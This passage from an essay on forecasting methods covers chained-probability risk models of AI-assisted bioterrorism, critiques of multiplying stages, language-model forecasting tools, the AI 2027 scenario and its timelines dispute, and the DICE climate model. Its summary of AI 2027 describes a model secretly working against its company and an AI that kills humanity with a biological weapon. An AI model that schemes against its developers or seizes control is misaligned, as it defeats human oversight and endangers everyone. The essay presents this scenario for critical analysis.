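| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 per million | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 per million | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Total | | | | | 0.81% | 5.7% |

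A fifth of these attempts would cause an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, are medians from simulations that draw every factor at random from a range. The PhDs account for most of the risk today, but only about a fifth of it in the AI scenario.

The scenario assumes that AI raises the graduates' technical success rate from 1% to 11%. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with mid-2025 models found no such increase. Righetti also assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try, because success looks more achievable. This is a plausible guess, but without this assumption the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

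The evidence is best for the first and last factors, the number of people and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated the first by scaling up education and wealth statistics from the United States, and the last from the history of natural epidemics. The estimate of technical skill draws on the 2025 expert survey, an earlier expert estimate and error rates from fields such as surgery. The estimates of practical success and motivation rely on databases of terrorist plots and comparisons with other crimes, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. The estimate of the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic relies largely on private conversations with experts.

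Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. In the AI scenario, their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000, so the scenario adds roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates in a draft, which probably brought their own closer to them. Even so, some of the reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

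These figures for "expected deaths" are medians, though the term should mean an average. A few simulations with very high values pull the average far above the median. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year.

### How errors grow

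Modest errors in six factors can produce a large error in the product. If every factor is 20% too high, the product is 1.2⁶ = 3 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is then exp(√6 × ln f), where f is the typical error in one factor:

| Error in each factor | Product, all errors in one direction | Product, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |
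| 1.5 times | 11 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 64 times | 5.5 times |

When some factors are much more uncertain than others, they account for most of the uncertainty in the result. For the PhDs, Righetti's 90% range for the share who would try extends a factor of ten in each direction, while the range for technical skill extends a factor of about three. If the errors in the five factors that determine this group's epidemic risk are independent, the combined range extends a factor of about 19 in each direction. Knowing the PhDs' technical skill exactly would reduce that factor only to 15, while knowing exactly what share would try would reduce it to six. Laboratory trials are therefore a slow way to reduce the uncertainty about today's risk, although they may be the best way to estimate how much AI changes it.

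### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose a tenth of the people who attempt a three-step task are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, while everyone else passes each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 17% at every step, and 17% cubed is 0.5%. But skilled people make up a growing share of those who reach each later step, so the true success rate is 5.2%, more than ten times as high. Righetti's reviewers raised this problem, and the model's figures for practical success include an upward adjustment for it.

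Treating linked steps as independent can also make the product too high. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI systems become dangerous and a 50% chance that governments fail to pass a safety law. Multiplying gives a 30% chance of both. But if dangerous systems would alarm governments enough to lower that second chance to 20%, the correct figure would be 12%.

The same error has been made in court. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two babies after a pediatrician had squared the 1-in-8,500 chance of one unexplained infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure is valid only if one such death doesn't make a second more likely in the same family. The conviction was overturned in 2003 (Fallacy Files, *The Independence Fallacy*).

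### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thinks people shouldn't forecast by multiplying the probabilities of stages, a practice he calls the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

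Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget possible other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely. For example, someone who never gives a stage more than a 90% chance can't give an outcome with 20 stages more than about a 12% chance.

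Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead for later revival, would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), points out that every probability he used was already conditional on the earlier steps. Kaufman agrees that it's hard to imagine a series of surprises and fully take in their implications. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying together the shares of people who complete each step leading to a purchase, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final number.

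A direct estimate also depends on assumptions about the stages but leaves them unstated. Someone who puts today's yearly risk at 5% and accepts Righetti's other factors must believe that people are about 30 times as likely to try as Righetti thinks. Writing down the stages lets other people argue about that number. This is a good reason to do the calculation and compare it with a direct estimate, though it isn't enough to justify trusting the product.

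Neither writer properly tests whether long chains are biased. Yudkowsky gives two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's, and Kaufman replies that it would take many more to find out whether the method usually helps or hurts.

### Trees that language models build

Conducting more than 20 interviews and carefully wording 75 questions takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Several recent systems automate parts of the process. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to name the disputed facts that a forecast depends on, or to split a question into roughly independent parts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one agent writes up to five subquestions and others forecast them without seeing the main question. The first agent then decides how to use their answers,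 so its final forecast doesn't have to agree with them.

AuditForecast, the system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), is stricter. It starts with the odds of an event before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by one number for each piece of evidence. That number is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Starting from a 10% chance, two pieces that each triple the odds bring the forecast to 50%. If both are news reports of the same fact, the forecast should be 25%, because the fact should count only once.

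Language models have also supplied estimates for large risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts and produced thousands of estimates. One human expert then checked all the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. Because one model played all five experts, their estimates probably share many of its errors, which averaging wouldn't remove.

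A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists four tests of these simulated experts. The researchers checked whether the estimates followed the difficulty of known hacking tasks, whether the estimated benefit from AI rose with the difficulty of the tasks it could do, and whether estimates moved in the right direction when attackers or defenders became stronger. They also compared the trends with those from groups of human experts. These tests can expose nonsensical estimates, but estimates that pass all four could still be far too high or too low.

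The same problem affects a result that participants in a 2026 workshop found promising, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Simulated experts' risk estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were twice what it should be, and multiplying six such estimates would give a result 64 times too high. The workshop report adds that benchmarks such as ForecastBench don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

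McCaslin and colleagues propose a more direct check for their trees. When the 2030 questions resolve, the researchers could ask the same people for new extinction forecasts and compare these with the conditional forecasts they gave earlier. Researchers could test an AI forecaster the same way within months by using questions that resolve sooner.

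## The AI 2027 scenario and the record of AI progress forecasts

A scenario follows only one branch of a conditional tree at each step and tells the result as a story. The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others published in April 2025. It combines AI capabilities, rivalry between the United States and China, and government action in a single timeline.

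In the story, an invented US company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In mid-2026, China's leaders start to nationalize AI research and move chips to a single site. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and the US president responds with cyberattacks. A month later, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of its best engineer much faster and more cheaply. In July, outside testers find that a smaller model, after extra training, can give amateurs detailed help with biological weapons. In August, the White House tightens chip export controls and asks for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. In October, a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against the company.

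The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead, and its AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down, humans keep control, and the United States makes a deal with China's AI.

### What each added detail costs

A forecast gives the probability of an event, however it comes about. A scenario describes one way it could come about, so each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Here are invented probabilities for part of the plot:

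| Detail | Chance, given the details above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A US company automates coding by the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| China steals the weights of its best model | 50% | 20% |
| The United States responds with cyberattacks | 60% | 12% |
| A whistleblower reveals that a model may be misaligned | 40% | 4.8% |
| All of this happens in the months given | 10% | 0.5% |

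The story can be useful even with a 0.5% chance of happening, because a government that prepares for a theft in February will be nearly as well prepared for one in May. But the government should plan around the total probability of all scenarios that include a theft, which a single story can't provide.

People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second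 event can't be more likely, because it is a special case of the first, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the story easier to believe.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Readers of a scenario are in the same position, because they see one well-explained path and none of the alternatives.

### What the team modeled and what it narrated

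The dates for AI capabilities come partly from quantitative models. A timelines model forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, and a takeoff model forecasts how quickly AI will improve after that. In the scenario, an AI system that outperforms people at all AI research follows in August 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

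The thefts, negotiations and votes in AI 2027 have no comparable model. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A supplement on security argues that no US AI project is on track to keep its models safe from foreign governments by 2027, but weak security doesn't determine when China would act. AI 2027 also says that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, but gives no probabilities for them.

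*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no government slowdown, no major supply chain disruption and no large catastrophe. Its forecast is therefore conditional on the absence of some events that governments in the AI 2027 story consider, such as a blockade of Taiwan. A reader who wants the overall chance of a superhuman coder by 2027 has to account for those events separately.

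The team called 2027 its modal year, meaning the single most likely one. Its medians, the dates by which the milestone was as likely as not to have arrived, were later because the milestone could arrive decades after 2027 but only a few years before it. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### If the capabilities arrive later

Suppose AI progresses at only part of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, and every other event shifts with it:

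| Event | Scenario | At 90% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| Tighter US chip export controls | August 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| Whistleblower's leak | October 2027 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |

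Slower progress would change the scenario's politics as well as its dates. At 65% of the pace, the White House would be deciding on export controls in the month of a presidential election, and the leak would come a few weeks after a new president's inauguration. OpenBrain would have an extra year to improve its security and might prevent the theft. China would have more time to make its own chips.

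Slower progress would also change the decision to race or slow down. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. If both companies progressed at 65% of the story's pace, DeepCent would take about three months to close the same gap in capability, so a pause would be less risky for OpenBrain.

A forecast of war given a late superhuman coder doesn't measure what a deliberate slowdown would do, because it mixes delays that have different causes. The coder might be late because the research turns out to be hard, which would leave the rivalry roughly as the story describes it. It might also be late because China blockades Taiwan, in which case the geopolitical crisis would come first and slow AI development.

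### The dispute over the timelines model

One of the model's two methods extrapolates the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

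With a constant doubling time, n doublings take 4.5n months. If each takes 10% less time, they take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45. The table applies these formulas to the horizon each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need, assuming 2,000 working hours a year:

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic's median) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
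| 20,000 hours (Lifland's median) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Any length, however long | No limit | By December 2028 |

These dates leave out both the time needed to make the system fast and cheap and the speedup from AI doing AI research. They still show why critics focused on the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes less time than the last, multiplying the required horizon by 80 delays the coder's arrival by only eight months, and the horizon becomes infinite before 2029.

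Critics objected that very little data supported such a curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more evidence would be desirable, but said a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out important ones. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is probably a smaller step than going from one day to two. They said their model still gave a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even for someone certain that the trend has no built-in acceleration. That is a fair defense of treating 2027 as possible, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on a judgment about the curve.

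The other method starts from the date when AI systems master a research engineering benchmark, then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people tend to discover more gaps once AI systems close the original ones. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also seem to have expected more difficulty. Their median with this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

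The model also contained a coding error. The AI speedup of research was supposed to increase gradually, for example from 1.1 times at the start to 1.87 times halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06 times at that halfway point. This made the median forecast about nine months earlier. Separately, the curve in a widely shared graph was not a path that the model had produced.

On December 31, 2025, the team replaced the model. The new version predicts an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The medians have moved a lot since then:

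| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mainly to faster growth in time horizons and to the quality of new coding models. By August, they were also anchoring the model to company revenue and to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The three anchoring methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

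### The story compared with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August they updated it to 70% to 90%. The February figure was also 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, with a median of 84%.

Some of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions were too high and others were too low. It predicted that AI systems would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The gap was much larger for the leading company's revenue by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares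 the predicted $38 billion with Anthropic's actual rate of around $65 billion.

The main geopolitical prediction due by now did worse. AI 2027 predicted that China would begin merging its AI companies in mid-2026, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated chatbots, written reasoning and AI agents, but also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and a split of the internet into ideological camps, which mostly didn't happen. The narrated part of AI 2027 has so far held up less well than the modeled part, but this comparison is informal rather than scored, and one missed prediction about China is weak evidence.

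In November 2026, new evidence sharply changed the forecasts. The evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was less than 4%.

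They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which directly gives a conditional forecast. In these futures, the median date for an AI system that can replace a company's human AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. This procedure is risky when the condition was so unlikely in the model, because the remaining futures are the model's least typical ones and the surprise may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider that possibility and also use several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. They all now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

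Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data about how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. At 80% reliability, the original scenario implies time horizons 111 and 114 times as long as those measured inside the two companies. Real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, and some may be impossible, so part of the gap comes from the type of task. But the scenario's superhuman coder has to do real work, so the company data are relevant. They don't directly contradict METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and the overall speed of research. An AI system that often fails at long tasks could still speed up research a lot by doing many short ones.

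### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Any forecast of how AI will affect epidemics or wars depends partly on when the AI capabilities arrive. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and found that most people had expected slower progress. Todd's own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most, appear in the first two rows:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
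|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, who helped write the 2027 scenario, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of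 these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Brier score for that forecast is 0.95² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. A single miss proves little, because one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. The other misses in the same direction make bad luck less plausible, but they aren't independent evidence, because faster progress in AI reasoning would raise the mathematics and programming scores together. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

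Forecasts for 2025 were also better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents predicted a score of 88%, but the actual score was 81%. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far. Making every AI forecast more dramatic would therefore make some of them less accurate.

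Errors in forecasting the pace of AI progress carry over into forecasts of overall risk, even if the conditional forecasts are perfect. In an invented example, the risk of an epidemic is 2% if AI systems have some capability and 0.5% if they don't. A forecaster who gives the capability a 20% chance gets an overall risk of 0.8%, but if the right chance was 90%, the overall risk should have been 1.85%. The experts who thought models were years from matching top virologists made this kind of error. A planner can reduce the effect of such errors by asking for both conditional forecasts and updating the chance of the capability separately.

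### When more capable models forecast worse

Better AI forecasters may not solve this problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) found that more capable models did worse on a class of questions about quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop or reverse.

The study tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, though not every model completed every test. Each model saw the history of a series and gave five percentiles for its future value. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which is in effect the Brier score added up over every possible threshold:

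CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, y is the actual value, and the term in square brackets is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from scoring one threshold. Two models each give an epidemic a 50% chance of exceeding 1,000 cases, but one puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 100,000. If 800 people fall ill, both get the same Brier score on the 1,000-case question. The penalty for the 90th percentile, one component of the CRPS, is a tenth of its overshoot above the actual count, which is 420 for the first model and 9,920 for the second.

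To isolate the cause, the researchers generated 50 epidemics in which cases rose exponentially until a public health intervention reversed the trend. The models saw only 60 steps of the rise. A control group of series grew in a straight line before a similar crash. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy, so a negative number means that more capable models did worse:

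| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, nearest date | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

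The more capable models raised their 90th percentiles to follow the accelerating growth, while their 10th percentiles hardly changed. When growth stopped, those 90th percentiles were far too high. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45, so a benchmark that uses only such questions would not reveal the problem.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, so these series can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles data are stronger evidence because they cover 1,339 outbreaks chosen without regard to severity. The more capable models had higher 90th percentiles, which followed the actual seasonal peaks better. In routine seasons, which were more common, those percentiles were well above the outcome, and these seasons accounted for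 most of the penalty.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 models suggests that both size and training contribute to the error. On the simulated epidemics, training the raw model to be an assistant increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

Telling the models what the data represented helped in some cases. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation it made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still extrapolated the trend, giving median forecasts about seven million times too high.

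These models had no search tools, and most experiments used minimal reasoning. The effect in Freeciv was stronger, at −0.56, among models that did reason, so more reasoning may not remove it. But a full AI forecaster could look up how earlier epidemics or periods of inflation ended.

The results are consistent with the record of forecasters underestimating AI, because the two errors occur in different situations. People who expect a trend to slow down make forecasts that are too low if it continues, while a model that assumes the trend will continue makes forecasts that are far too high if something stops it. AI progress has mostly continued so far, but a treaty, a strict new law or a war over Taiwan could stop it. Merrill and colleagues did not test any time series of AI progress, so it is unclear which error current AI forecasters would make in predicting it.

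### Unscored links between AI and geopolitics

There seems to be no scored set of forecasts linking AI capabilities to export controls, Taiwan or US-China negotiations. Nardo thinks these questions will increasingly determine how AI develops, and notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland's team treats the political response as an outside input to its models.

Anyone could start such a record with the events in the scenario. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the United States tightens chip export controls within six months if a company announces by the end of 2027 that it has automated coding, and the chance that it does so over a fixed six months of 2028 if no company has. Only one of the two conditions would hold, so each pair of questions would produce only one score. Forecasters would need many pairs about different capabilities, countries and deadlines. The questions would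 also have to resolve within months rather than decades for the scores to be useful while the policies are still under discussion.

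## Integrated assessment models of climate and of AI

The models behind AI 2027 take the political response to AI as an outside input, so a crisis over Taiwan can't slow AI progress unless someone adds it by hand. Climate economists have been linking different fields in integrated assessment models since about 1990. In these models, equations from one field supply the inputs for the next, and the last field's results feed back into the first field's equations. The most widely used is William Nordhaus's DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. The United States and other governments have used it to estimate the harm from carbon emissions.

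### One trip around the DICE loop

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. It advances in five-year steps:

1. Capital, labor and productivity determine world output.
2. Output causes emissions, at first about 0.29 tons of CO₂ per $1,000. This ratio initially falls by 1.5% a year, and climate policy cuts emissions further.
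3. CO₂ builds up in the atmosphere. The oceans and land absorb a smaller share of it as they fill up.
4. The planet warms after a delay. Each doubling of the CO₂ concentration eventually adds 3 °C.
5. Warming destroys a share of output.
6. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which determines the capital for the next step.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how far to cut emissions to maximize the well-being of all generations, with later ones counting for less. Under current policies, warming reaches 3.6 °C in 2100 and reduces output that year by 4.4%. The planner's best policy limits warming to 2.6 °C and the loss to 2.3%.

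### What the damage curve implies

Step 5 has the least evidence behind it. An earlier draft, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives the equation with its number:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Here Ω is the share of output lost and T is the warming since 1765 in °C. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 9 = 3.1%, and at 6 °C it is 0.003467 × 36 = 12.5%.

The 3.1% is the sum of three parts: 1.6 percentage points from a synthesis of published studies, 1.0 from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 from the modelers' own allowance for everything else. The studies in the synthesis mostly leave out extreme weather, biodiversity loss and social unrest.

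The 12.5% comes only from the decision to square the temperature. Here are four curves that all give the same loss at 3 °C:

| Loss grows with | 2 °C | 3 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Its square (DICE) | 1.4% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Its cube | 0.9% | 3.1% | 25% |
| Its fourth power | 0.6% | 3.1% | 50% |

The curves differ by 1.5 percentage points at 2 °C, which would be hard to detect in economic data, and by 44 points at 6 °C. The DICE curve implies that a very hot world would be rich. The draft projects world output of $774 trillion in 2100, and a 12.5% loss would still leave more than five times the output of 2015.

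Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the curve to warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it beyond that. They consider this range sufficient because their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. But warming reaches 5.4 °C by 2150 in the draft's current-policy scenario, so the later part of the calculation relies on extrapolation.

They also tried a curve with a 9% loss at 3 °C, nearly three times the loss in the first curve. This raised the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from one extra ton of CO₂, from $50 to $124. But both curves are quadratic, so the test doesn't cover uncertainty about the curve's shape.

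Economists also disagree about whether warming reduces output once or slows its growth, according to *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*. A one-time loss of 0.1% stays at 0.1%, while growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower leaves output about 8% lower after 80 years.

### The discount rate

Most of the harm from a ton of CO₂ occurs decades later, so its present value depends heavily on how much future harm counts today. The last column gives the social cost of carbon that Barrage and Nordhaus calculated for 2020:

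| Discount rate | $100 of harm in 100 years counts as | Social cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |
| 4% | $1.98 | $49 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 1% | $36.97 | $485 |

The discount rate is partly an ethical choice. In the 2023 draft, well-being counts for 1% less with each year into the future. An extra dollar also matters less as people get richer, and its value falls by about 1.5% for each 1% that consumption grows. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is therefore about 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%. Nordhaus chose these values to match market returns. A critic who thinks a person's well-being should count equally in any century would remove the 1% annual discount on well-being, and measurement can't settle that disagreement.

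Barrage and Nordhaus reply that different models give similar costs once they use the same discount rate. This is a good reason to publish a table of costs by discount rate instead of a single figure, but it's weaker evidence that the costs are right, because the models draw on much of the same research.

### Catastrophes and missing links

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophe can matter more than everything else in the calculation, so it is wrong to plan for the average outcome. The draft's formula for well-being, −2/√c, shows why. Here c is a person's consumption, with 1 as the normal level. A 12.5% fall in consumption lowers well-being from −2 to −2.14. A 99% fall lowers it to −20, so even a 1% chance of that lowers expected well-being by 0.18, more than the 0.14 lost from a certain 12.5% fall. Each further hundredfold fall in consumption makes the loss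 about ten times as large. The expected loss therefore has no limit unless such disasters become more than ten times rarer at each step.

Nordhaus objected that this result holds only in the special case where well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of disaster shrinks slowly. Societies can also change course once they see that warming is worse than expected. These objections to an infinite loss are reasonable, but a large finite loss would be enough to change policy.

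In DICE, holding warming to 2 °C instead of the planner's preferred 2.6 °C reduces the present value of all future consumption by only about 0.2%, from $6,659 trillion to $6,647 trillion. Someone who distrusts the damage curve could reasonably accept that cost as insurance. However, the estimate assumes that every country adopts the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

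That assumption is also an example of a missing link. Crop failures could cause conflicts, and countries in conflict might abandon a climate agreement, which would raise emissions. DICE has no equations for conflict or cooperation, so this chain can't occur in it. A higher carbon price also doesn't speed up the invention of cleaner technology in DICE.

Modelers can add a link once someone has measured it. Older versions of DICE assumed that oceans and land absorb a fixed share of CO₂. Research then showed that about 30% of a small release remains in the air after a century, but 70% of a very large one does, and the 2023 version includes this effect. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost* used a model of world trade to turn changes in crop yields into economic losses. It has estimates for 1, 2 and 3 °C but extends them in a straight line to higher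 temperatures, so modelers may still have to extrapolate even with better links.

Nordhaus's general defense of leaving things out is that a small model makes the main trade-offs easier to understand. This is true for the choice between consuming now and later, but a small model doesn't help predict whether warming will cause a war.

### Pindyck's objection to precise answers

The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls climate integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis, because modelers choose important inputs arbitrarily and the damage equations have no theoretical or empirical foundation. He considers them worse than having no model, because a figure like $66 a ton gives policymakers a false impression of knowledge.

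Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, rejects the common defense of giving each uncertain input a range and running the model thousands of times. In a later passage quoted in *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he says that economists don't know the right ranges or even the right equations. For example, doubling the coefficient of the quadratic damage curve raises the loss at 6 °C to 25%, but a fourth-power curve raises it to 50% without changing the loss at 3 °C. Thousands of runs with the quadratic curve would not show this difference. Pindyck would rather vary a few important inputs one at a time and show how the answer changes.

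The best reply is that a government comparing the costs and benefits of a new rule has to give emissions some value, since leaving them out values them at zero. This justifies using a rough figure, but not treating it as accurate to two digits.

DICE's forecasting record also supports Pindyck's distinction between knowledge and guesswork. The 1992 version projected a CO₂ concentration of 399 parts per million and warming of 1.17 °C for 2015, and the actual figures were about 402 and 1.15 °C. Its economic projections did much worse. The 1992 version put world output in 2100 at $109 trillion, compared with $774 trillion in the 2023 draft. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster", even though part of that change comes from a different way of converting currencies.

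### How the carbon cost has moved

Rerunning the 1992 model gives a social cost of $18 a ton under current policies. The 2023 draft gives $61, and the published version $66, all in 2019 dollars.

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* changes the inputs to its estimate in stages to show which matter most. The 2016 version of DICE puts the social cost of CO2 at $44 a ton. New climate equations, new economic projections and a 3% discount rate raise this to $59, and new damage estimates for four sectors raise it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2% then raises it to $185, which is a larger increase than all the earlier steps combined, even though it changes no fact about the climate.

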